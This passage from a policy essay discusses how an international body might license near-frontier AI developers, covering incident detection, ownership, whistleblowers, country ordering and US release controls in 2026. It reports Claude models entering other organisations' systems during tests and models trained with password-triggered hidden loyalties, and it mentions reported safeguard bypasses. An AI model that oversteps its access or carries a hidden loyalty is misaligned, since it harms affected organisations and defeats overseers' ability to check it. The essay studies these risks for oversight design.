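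The bound also assumes that inspectors detect every incident. If they detect only a share *d*, it rises to 3/(*nd*), so if half of all incidents go undetected, a rate of 2 per cent is still possible after 300 clean trials. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of cheating reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows how rare and hard to find they can be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a sample of 300 transcripts would contain a case less than 1 per cent of the time. The scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case,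 from January 2026. It came to light in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no further case as serious.

If Anthropic had applied for a licence in June, it could honestly have reported a clean record. A newcomer that keeps few logs could go on reporting one indefinitely, because its incidents might never be detected. A similar problem arose in the *AI Safety Index*, where DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Some experts gave the companies credit for this, while others thought there was not much to evaluate.

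### Records that win licences

If licences went to applicants with clean records, applicants would have the same reason as licensees not to look for incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic raised its own estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". An applicant would hesitate to raise its estimate if doing so could lead regulators to refuse it a licence.

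A harsher penalty for hiding incidents deters developers only if it makes up for the chance of not being caught. Suppose an audit would uncover a hidden incident one time in five. A developer that cares only about the expected penalty will report the incident if the penalty for hiding it is more than five times the penalty for reporting it. If audits find more hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding them can be smaller. Old incidents need different treatment, because developers will have hidden some of them before the rules existed. The licensing body could set a period before the first applications in which developers may disclose past incidents without harming their chances. Any undisclosed past incident discovered later would count heavily against them.

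The licensing body could also search every applicant's logs itself, using the same tools and effort for each. It would compare incidents per million tasks searched, so an applicant wouldn't look safer just because it hadn't searched for its own incidents. Applicants could earn credit for finding a failure quickly, telling the people it affected and fixing the cause. Inspectors would set the severity categories to avoid rewarding trivial reports. An applicant that had reported a serious incident and fixed it well might then rank above one with no reported incidents and poor logs.

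Conduct that costs a developer money is better evidence than its promises, although people disagree about how to read it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Amodei cites strict biological safeguards, a delay in releasing the Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin cites Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable, and a letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents on a misconfiguration, which the company later retracted. Amodei accepts that Anthropic handled some matters badly but defends the policy change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them. A licensing body does not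 need to settle whether the company is sincere, because it can write the original commitment to stop into the licence, so that the company cannot withdraw it alone.

### Who owns and controls the applicant

Bank supervisors routinely vet owners and managers. In the European Union, anyone who wants to hold at least 10 per cent of a bank's capital or votes, or enough to influence its management significantly, needs approval first. The European Central Bank also applies a "fit and proper" test to the directors of the largest banks, which covers their experience, reputation, conflicts of interest and time for the job, and whether the board as a whole has the right skills. Assessing the board as a whole would be useful after an exclusive phase, because few candidates for a licensee's board would have recent frontier experience, but the board could recruit one or two people who had worked on the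 project.

Anthropic's filing to go public shows why the test must cover influence as well as shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by a separate company. Public shareholders get almost no control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that voting power.

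A supervisor that checked only who owned 10 per cent of the equity could miss the two bodies that matter most, the trust and the founders' company. A test of votes and influence would identify both. The licensing body should therefore vet every trustee and founder, and repeat this whenever one is replaced. It should also read the rules of the founders' company. The founders lose control only after their number in the company has been below three for 90 days, so three founders could still hold the 50.1 per cent. If the company decided by simple majority, two of them could then decide most matters put to Anthropic's shareholders.

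This structure helps safety because investors who want faster growth cannot replace the board, and trustees who hold no stock have less reason to hurry. The drawback is that hardly anyone outside can correct the founders if they are the problem. The trust could act through the board, but electing directors is a slow way to stop a training run. Although the trust's power has no end date, the company's rules allow that power to be amended. Before granting a licence, the licensing body should find out who can amend it and require its own consent to any change in control. Otherwise, an applicant could qualify for a licence and then come under different control.

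### Who can overrule the safety staff

At several companies in 2026, either senior management decided whether to halt a release or it was unclear who did. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, according to the Future of Life Institute. It remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of executives. Meta's framework gives the board no power over such decisions, and xAI's does not define who makes them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer and has outsiders check whether it follows its own procedures, though the experts still criticised the lack of independent audits.

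A licence could let the head of safety halt a training run alone, but require the agreement of the board's independent directors and notice to the licensing body before the run restarts. A chief executive whose company is competing for customers has a strong reason to doubt safety warnings. The argument for letting executives overrule safety staff is that the staff may be too cautious, and somebody must weigh a doubtful warning against the losses from stopping. To limit needless halts, the board could review each one within a few days.

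Outside evaluators based at the company could check whether this works. Since October 2026, six METR staff have had desks, company hardware and nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as its own risk team, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Amodei compares the idea to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last objection is the strongest, but it would not apply if a licensing body appointed the evaluators and a company that expelled them lost its licence. Rotating evaluators between licensees every year or two would make friendships less likely to cloud their judgement.

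### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about a problem long before inspectors do. Of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index*, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The best policies offer anonymous channels and cover breaches of a company's safety framework, but even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on some aspects of how they handle reports, such as investigation standards and quality control. The index's experts also found that several companies' conduct did not match their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

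The licensing body should interview former employees and read the agreements they signed when they left. The licence terms should void any clause that stops staff from talking to inspectors. An engineer who loses a job at one of the first three or four licensees has few other places to do the same work. The international project could employ such engineers while the licensing body investigates, but it should have no say in the outcome, since it would benefit if a competitor were found at fault.

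### State laboratories and companies

A state laboratory has no investors and need not sell its models, so it has less commercial reason to rush. But its government may be its owner, its main customer and its supervisor. When those roles conflict, a minister could tell the supervisor not to enforce the rules. When the state supervises a private company, it is at least acting against a business it does not own. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of the model's public release, citing national security. We can't tell from that case whether the department would have acted as quickly against a government laboratory.

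Having one ministry own a state laboratory and another supervise it would help a little, but both usually answer to the same head of government. The licensing body should therefore supervise the laboratory directly, with inspectors from other member states. It should also find out who can dismiss the director and whether a court or parliament can examine the laboratory's work. Whistleblowers may face prison under secrecy laws, so before its laboratory could apply, the sponsoring state would have to make it legal for them to report to the licensing body.

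A government could control a nominally private developer through contracts, a special share or informal pressure. Companies may also know little about what governments do with their models. When journalists asked Amodei about the possible role of Anthropic's system in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it. If a government buys much of a developer's output or can veto its decisions, the licensing body should apply the tests for a state laboratory.

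Comparing developers from different countries also takes care. Chinese developers publish few voluntary commitments, which the Future of Life Institute thinks may partly reflect a system in which the state sets expectations and companies follow them. Fines for violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover. But the institute's experts described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". A fair test would credit a developer for binding rules that its regulator enforces, and then assess what the developer does about dangers those rules do not cover.

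### A model that serves one faction

Either kind of applicant might train a model with a secret loyalty to a founder, a minister or a party. An ordinary safety case protects poorly against this, because the people who planted the loyalty might also write the case. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's report is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. An outsider should check that claim even when the company is honest.

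Testing the finished model can find a crude bias, such as helping one party's supporters with requests that it refuses from their opponents. But testing can't reliably find a loyalty that stays hidden until someone gives a password. A password of four words in order, each from a list of 10,000, has 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 300 years. For the same reason, no number of clean trials on ordinary requests would set a useful upper limit on the estimated risk.

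Inspectors would have a better chance of catching the loyalty while someone was planting it. The licensee should record all training data and every change to the training code, naming the person who made each change and a second person who approved it. Inspectors could examine unexplained additions and rerun parts of the training. The licensee should also publish the specification of how its model should behave, including a rule against helping its owners or its government seize power unlawfully. In the 2026 index, Anthropic was the only company that disclosed both such a specification and its system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model in use.

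These records would be less reliable if one faction controlled everyone who kept them. Inspectors from several member states should hold their own copies from the start of training. No single founder or official should be able to appoint both the people who train the model and the people who approve their changes. If a government refused these conditions for its state laboratory, the other members would have to trust the laboratory with a model whose loyalties they could not check.

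## Which countries' developers come first

More developers may pass these tests than there are licences. If the licensing body starts with three or four, it will have to choose between countries as well as developers. Each licensee works under the jurisdiction of a sponsoring state, which answers for its compliance. That state would gain jobs, tax revenue and probably the first use of a near-frontier model. A government that expects to wait years for one of its developers to be licensed may decide that the ban no longer serves its interests.

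### Five possible orders

The members could start with developers from the countries that founded and funded the project. These governments paid for it before anyone knew whether it would work, and a promise of early licences might have persuaded them to join. But the founders may not be the largest funders. In Forethought's plan, the founders other than the United States would hold an average of less than 2 per cent of the equity each, so China could join late and still own more than Britain or South Korea. The members would have to decide in advance whether to rank countries by how much they paid or by when they joined.

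Licensing allies' developers first would rely on existing trust. Belfield points out that the US already shares secret intelligence and develops weapons with its allies, and that they have convinced it that their security is adequate, so the members could start quickly. However, a country's friendship with the US is weak evidence of how carefully its developers train models.

Under certification, any state could sponsor a licensee once inspectors had confirmed that its laws and regulators met a common standard. Every government could improve its own chances by reforming its laws and regulators. But if 15 states passed, the licensing body would still need another rule to choose three or four developers.

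Rivals could enter in pairs, for example an American and a Chinese developer on the same day, so that neither country got a head start. The United Nations did something similar in 1955, when it admitted 16 states together after the Western powers and the Soviet Union had spent years blocking each other's candidates. The International Court of Justice had advised in 1948 that a UN member may not make its vote for one applicant conditional on the admission of another. Pairing would also make each developer wait for the other to qualify. If each has a 30 per cent chance of passing in any year and stays qualified afterwards, one developer waits 3.3 years on average and a pair waits 4.7. A government could also hold back its rival by letting its own candidate fail.

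Finally, each region could get one licence. This would spread skills and income most widely, but the UN has five regional groups, and a small first tier would have fewer licences than that. A region's licence might also go unused if none of its developers could afford the required security.

The table applies these orders to seven countries. It uses Forethought's list of founders, the allies the US government favoured in a 2025 export rule, and the UN's regional groups, in which the US counts in the Western group for elections. The certification column is the most speculative, because none of the seven yet requires a licence for frontier training.

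| Country | Founders and funders | Allies | Certification | Rival pairs | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | First | First | After a binding federal law | First, with China | Competes with the UK and France |
| China | After buying shares | Last | After admitting outside inspectors | First, with the US | Competes with India and South Korea |
| United Kingdom | First | First | After a binding law | Later | Competes with the US and France |
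| France | After buying shares | First | Early | Later | Competes with the US and the UK |
| South Korea | First | First | Early | Later | Competes with China and India |
| India | After buying shares | Middle | After a binding law | Later, perhaps with Pakistan | Competes with China and South Korea |
| Kenya | Last | Middle | Late, with help | Last | First |

China is the country most likely to leave if allies come first, and it might also leave if it had to buy its place from founders who were already training. The US would be the most likely to leave a regional scheme, since it could lose the only Western seat to France or Britain. It might also reject certification if inspectors failed it. Pairing suits China and the US but makes the other five countries wait for reasons unrelated to their conduct. India would probably refuse to be Pakistan's partner.

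France does best under certification or an allies-first order, and South Korea does well under every order except pairs and regions. Only regional seats clearly benefit Kenya. It has no frontier programme, so its government is more likely to stay and look for another supplier than to leave and build a model.

### Certifying the state instead of the developer

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the certification approach in detail. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, not firms or projects. It would check that a state had written the standards into law and that its regulators could enforce them. The state would then license developers itself. In one version, the state would issue separate licences for models above a limit such as 10^24 FLOP, for the firms that train them, and for data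 centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the US can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short. Similarly, certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. To get a certificate, a state might have to put these restrictions into its own law. Trager and colleagues expect this to remove a common weakness of treaties. States usually have to agree to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to others, whereas here the punishment would continue until states agreed to stop it. The system could collapse if a large market left, because others might follow.

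Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so a state with advanced laboratories would not have to open them to inspectors from rival countries. The organisation could also monitor companies for states that lack the staff, which is how Kenya might qualify. But a near-frontier licence needs closer supervision, especially if the applicant is state-owned, because certifying the regulator does not show that a particular laboratory can protect its weights. The proposal also leaves out military AI. Certification therefore works best as a condition a sponsoring state must meet before its developers can apply, with the licensing body still inspecting each developer.

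Belfield would use chips to enforce a similar standard. An International AI Agency would monitor each country's rules for frontier AI, and states in a Secure Chips Agreement would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to countries that failed to meet the standard. He takes this from the restrictions in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on nuclear exports to states without international safeguards. The agreement would need only a few members to work, because companies in the US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Stockpiling chips would not help an excluded country for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

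Belfield expects three objections: excluded states would smuggle chips or learn to make their own, countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would resent the hierarchy, and China might see the agreement as hostile. He responds that existing export controls gave China no way to regain access to chips, whereas certification would. Yet he thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely. Certification would then depend as much on a country's alliance with the US as on its regulation.

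*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts American and European access to new models. The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published articles of the AI Act. A US executive order of June 2026 gives the government a voluntary preview of models above a classified threshold. An honest certifier that required binding, public rules might therefore embarrass the US, which has most of the frontier developers, because France would pass more easily. The members would then have to delay the American licensees or weaken the test, and they would probably weaken it.

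### Founders, other members and states in good standing

Forethought proposes that the project's founders be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. It leaves out Taiwan, which is also essential, to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought calls the list unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control.

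Other countries, including China, may join by buying equity, which also gives them the right to buy frontier chips. A country that stays out can remain "in good standing" if it obeys the treaty's limit on training and does not attack members. The members let such a country share in profits, models and trade, and promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty.

Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the equity, with half of it split equally and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, India would receive about 0.9 per cent and Kenya about 0.06 per cent. If the yearly profit were $1 trillion, Kenya's share would be roughly $600 million. India would hold about half as much as the average founder other than the US, without having invested anything.

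These classes determine benefits and votes, but not which members' developers may train outside the project first. Any member may ask to train above 10^27 FLOP. In practice the founders would have the advantage, because they have the votes, the chips and the data centres. A late member that had paid for its shares could reasonably ask for a rule that did not depend on the founders' goodwill.

### The American tiers of 2025

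In January 2025, the US government's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted nearly every country into three tiers for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France and South Korea, faced few limits. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none of these chips. India, Kenya and most of the world were in the middle tier.

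A middle-tier country could import computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with the US. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year did not count towards the cap. Approved companies based in a middle-tier country could import up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. Approved companies from the top tier could build data centres in the middle tier, but could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one of those countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

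The caps in effect limited training. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, 50,000 chips need about two months for a run of 10^26 FLOP and 19 months for one of 10^27. With 320,000 chips, the larger run takes three months. Whether a company was approved after security checks therefore mattered more than the country's basic quota, which is a reason to judge developers as well as states.

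The tiers offended countries friendly to the US. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier, and the European Commission protested that the rule divided the EU's single market. Israel and Kenya were in the middle tier, although the US had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally the year before. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. One of its reasons was that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

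The US then made separate deals and decisions instead of issuing a new ranking. In November 2025 it allowed two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In January 2026 it began to review sales of the older H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The June order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 was another such decision. According to RUSI, the order also covered the Mythos 5 model and applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for everybody because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from other users.

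A country at the bottom of the old ranking thus gained a route to better chips, while citizens of countries at the top lost access to two of the best models overnight. Bargaining spares governments the insult of a published rank but leaves them even less sure of what they can count on. The licensing body would do better to publish criteria and let states work out where they stand.

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

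Published criteria can cause resentment too, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows. The group, which had 48 members in 2016, coordinates controls on nuclear exports and decides by consensus. It formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In 2011 the members agreed on criteria for exporting the technology to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can produce material for bombs. A recipient must belong to the NPT and comply with it, have no serious unresolved breach of its safeguards, control its own exports, and accept agreed standards for safety and physical protection. It must promise the supplier not to use the technology for explosives, and not to pass it on without consent. It must also accept wider inspections under an Additional Protocol, though the criteria accommodated Argentina and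 Brazil by allowing a regional arrangement instead. Suppliers should try to deliver enrichment equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy.

India cannot meet the first condition without giving up its weapons, because the treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers. Yet in 2008 the group had exempted India from its usual rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It could then buy reactors and fuel. Indian officials saw the 2011 criteria as taking back part of what the group had agreed to in 2008.

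India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. The US backed India, and India's supporters pointed to its record on nuclear exports. China argued that the group first needed criteria for all states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other members also had doubts about making India a special case, and opponents feared that another exception would reward India for staying outside the treaty. The group did not admit India at its meeting that June.

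The members of an AI agreement could avoid two of these mistakes. The first is setting a condition that latecomers can never meet, such as having tested a bomb before 1967 or having founded the project. Early licences for founders would be easier to defend if they expired and other states could qualify for the next round. The second is exempting a single important country. If China or India received a licence without meeting the published standard, every later refusal would look political.

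### What the excluded states can claim

States outside the first tier could argue for equal treatment because they accepted the same ban, and a catastrophe caused by a licensee could kill their citizens too. Critics of the NPT make a similar complaint. Under that treaty, most countries renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament negotiations, while five countries kept their weapons and still have them. Governments therefore have good reason to doubt a promise that the first AI licensees' privilege will be temporary.

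Equal rights require that all states face the same test, that somebody other than the first licensees judges it, and that each state has a realistic way to pass. They don't require that every country train a near-frontier model at once, since each extra site adds a risk of theft for everybody. If a state can't pass soon, it has a claim to a share of the benefits.

Some middle powers would prefer to build advanced AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "bridge powers" for countries with talent and computing power but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. If a bridge power relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy its data, raise the price or cut it off. If it avoids them, its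 economy and armed forces may fall behind. National champions would be expensive and duplicate each other's work, and free models might stop appearing once governments considered them dangerous.

Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose a partnership with a few shared facilities, fewer than one per member country. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the models in proportion. Some might be full founders and others only research partners. Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. That total includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so it measures how many have ties abroad, not how many would move.

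Europe has begun something close to this with the European Future AI Initiative, a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027.

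This is a small budget for frontier development. The private commitments average €160 million a year, while the Oxford blueprint projects that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. The laboratory also gets public computing time and may find cheaper methods, but it could not keep up by building ever larger models on this money. It would need much more funding to use a near-frontier licence fully.

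China has taken a different approach. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. The agreement commits them to consultation, shared benefits and AI that is safe and fair. Xinhua's list of aims does not include a joint laboratory or a limit on training, so the organisation is not yet a rival project. But China would already have a headquarters, member countries and a forum if a Western-led licensing body turned Chinese developers away.

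### Does exclusion make states build their own?

The nuclear record suggests that an excluded state can develop a technology on its own if it has both the means and a strong motive. Britain and Canada sent scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Belfield notes that the US shut both out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, while Canada never built one. India lost foreign help with its reactors after its 1974 nuclear test and went on to build them itself, more slowly than it might have with imports.

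AI policy in 2026 supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. RUSI argues that the June order strengthened the push for "sovereign" AI. Around the same time, a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a British frontier model. Other countries have looked for a different supplier. Singapore's national programme, for example, builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the European initiative was launched in December, President Macron said Europeans had "no other choice" but to accelerate, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. But European plans for a joint laboratory are older than the order. In 2024, Belfield was already citing a proposal for €100 billion of EU research, so exclusion probably sped up an existing plan.

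Whether such a plan could break the agreement depends on how many chips the countries have. The blueprint counts 231,000 H100 equivalents in China in October 2025 and 79,000 in the G7 countries other than the US. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, and using all their chips, China could have completed a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months and the six G7 countries in about a year. These chip counts will grow. The blueprint forecast five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports a call for seven. Seven gigafactories of that size could finish the run in six weeks.

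Europe would have to buy most of those chips from American companies, which could stop selling if it left. The threat of a cutoff would work less well against China. Belfield wrote in 2024 that a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, but RUSI describes Chinese companies in 2026 as catching up in making their own chips. Europe also has some leverage, since the Dutch company ASML makes machines that the whole industry needs. Belfield thinks US allies could even threaten to start a joint project without the US, though he calls this a second-best option because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

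A rough calculation shows how these differences affect the decision to stay. Suppose that having its own near-frontier model is worth 100 to a state and that a licence in a later round is worth 60. A state that stays in the agreement gains 10 in access and profits, and one that leaves loses 20 in trade and chips. A European coalition with a 50 per cent chance of building the model alone would expect 30 from leaving, so it would stay if it thought its chance of a later licence was at least one in three. If China had an 80 per cent chance of building the model, it would expect 60 from leaving and would stay only if it thought its chance of a licence was at least five in six. Kenya, with almost no chance of building the model, would stay for the access alone.

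The values are invented, but the ranking is probably right. A credible promise of a later round could keep the middle powers from leaving, while China would want something close to a guarantee, which in practice means a place in the first round. By this calculation, Kenya has the least bargaining power, although its claim to fair treatment is as strong as any other country's. Kenya would get nothing if benefits went only to states that could threaten to leave.

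### An order that most states might accept

The best starting point is certification for every sponsoring state, followed by a first round that includes both an American and a Chinese developer. If one of the two failed the security or safety tests, the licensing body would hold its place open for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and let the other start at a lower ceiling. This would limit the passing developer's head start without letting either government block the other indefinitely.

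A third licence could go to a multinational laboratory like the European one, with room for Britain, South Korea or India to join. Many countries could share a single near-frontier site, which adds far less risk of theft than a separate laboratory for each. They would have to agree on who supervised it and who could withdraw their chips, and a laboratory backed by seven governments may be slow to make decisions. Still, a shared licence would satisfy more states than any national licence. The body could reserve any fourth licence for a region without a licensee and leave it unused until an applicant passed vetting.

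States whose developers are still waiting for licences would need access to the project's models that no single government could cut off. The project could serve the models from data centres in several member countries and promise a minimum period of supply. Before suspending supply, it could publish its reason and hear an appeal. India might also want computing time to adapt models for its own languages and industries. It could do this work in a monitored data centre without receiving the weights, much as the nuclear suppliers try to sell enrichment equipment that the buyer cannot copy.

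A 0.06 per cent share of the equity, Forethought's figure for Kenya, would bring the country money but little expertise. The licensing body could also offer Kenyan engineers and inspectors paid posts at the project and at the first licensees, and help Kenya's government build a regulator that could pass certification. The licensing body should set the date of the next round before it awards the first licences, while the states that will have to wait can still refuse to sign.

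## Who awards the licences and by what procedure

Even if the members agree on which countries come first, somebody still has to choose among the developers in each country. This could be done by the project, a separate international agency, national regulators or the industry itself.

### The project, an agency or national regulators

Forethought's draft treaty lets the organisation that runs the project decide who gets a licence. Its staff would have trained stronger models than any applicant, so they would probably spot a weak safety case sooner than anyone else. But they would also be choosing their own competitors, and the project's owners would have money at stake. Suppose the project makes a profit of $1 trillion a year and a licensee takes $50 billion of it. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would lose $26 billion. An American licensee would more than make up for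 that loss, because the full $50 billion would go to an American company, whereas the US would get nothing back from a Chinese one. The US would also hold a majority of the votes, so it could favour American applicants for this reason alone.

The project could also protect itself by admitting only the developers least likely to compete with it. It should therefore give evidence about applicants but not vote on them. It would still have some influence, because assessors who had never trained a frontier model would find its advice hard to challenge.

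A separate agency would have no models to sell, but it would struggle to find experts. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by three former officials and policy researchers, notes that the people who can test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. During an exclusive phase, many of them would work for the project, and the agency would have to recruit them from it. The agency would also attract spies, as the article warns about a proposed American body with early access to every leading company's models. An international agency would hold the applicants' network plans and the results of attacks on them. It could reduce the danger by inspecting this material on the applicants' premises and taking away only its conclusions.

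If licence fees funded the agency, it would lose income whenever it refused an applicant. Members could avoid this by funding it through fixed contributions, set for several years at a time so that no government could threaten the budget over a single decision. If the board decided by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, one government could block every applicant from a rival country.

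Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, national regulators would issue the licences. These regulators know the local companies and can enforce an order the same day. But each would judge its own country's developers, and common rules would not stop a regulator from being lenient with a favourite or harsh with a company its government disliked.

### American release approvals in 2026

In 2026, US federal law did not require a licence to release an AI model, but for several weeks the government influenced who could use the best models of two companies. Although these decisions concerned finished models rather than permission to train new ones, they are the closest recent example of a national government using wide discretion over frontier developers.

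Some officials had earlier compared the oversight they wanted to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, after the agency that approves medicines in the US. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ruled this out. It asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered, and the developers and the government would choose the trusted partners together. The order states that nothing in that part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and that the order as a whole creates no rights anyone could enforce in court.

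Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export licence requirement that led Anthropic to shut off its Fable and Mythos models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown considers the order unprecedented. The department had previously applied such controls to weights and source code, not to a model itself. The department also treated remote access to the models as an export, although in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had concluded that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

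The government then restored access in stages. On 26 June it waived the Mythos licence requirement for a list of trusted partners, including American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government lifted the controls on both models the following week, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included detecting and addressing security risks.

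The US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the government's first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI first released the model to around 20 companies that the government had approved (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). In early July, after further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a source told Axios that the government had given the "green light" for a general launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was up to the companies.

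In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes making "many changes" after talks with the administration and calls the government's technical capabilities "impressive". The talks may have improved the product, but OpenAI also had good reason to be polite to officials who would see its next model.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a response from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the scheme "'voluntary' in name only". It argues that the steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because after the action against Anthropic other companies could hardly treat a request as optional. Without public rules, a president could hypothetically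 give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor released its own.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president.

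The security argument for acting quickly was serious. An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks. If that was right, every day of public access gave more people a chance to do the same, and a published explanation might have shown them how. Congress could not have passed a law in time.

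Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, reporting that the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The company supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

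Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that it was unclear why the department had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. It suggests that the department behind the order could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models might have the same weakness.

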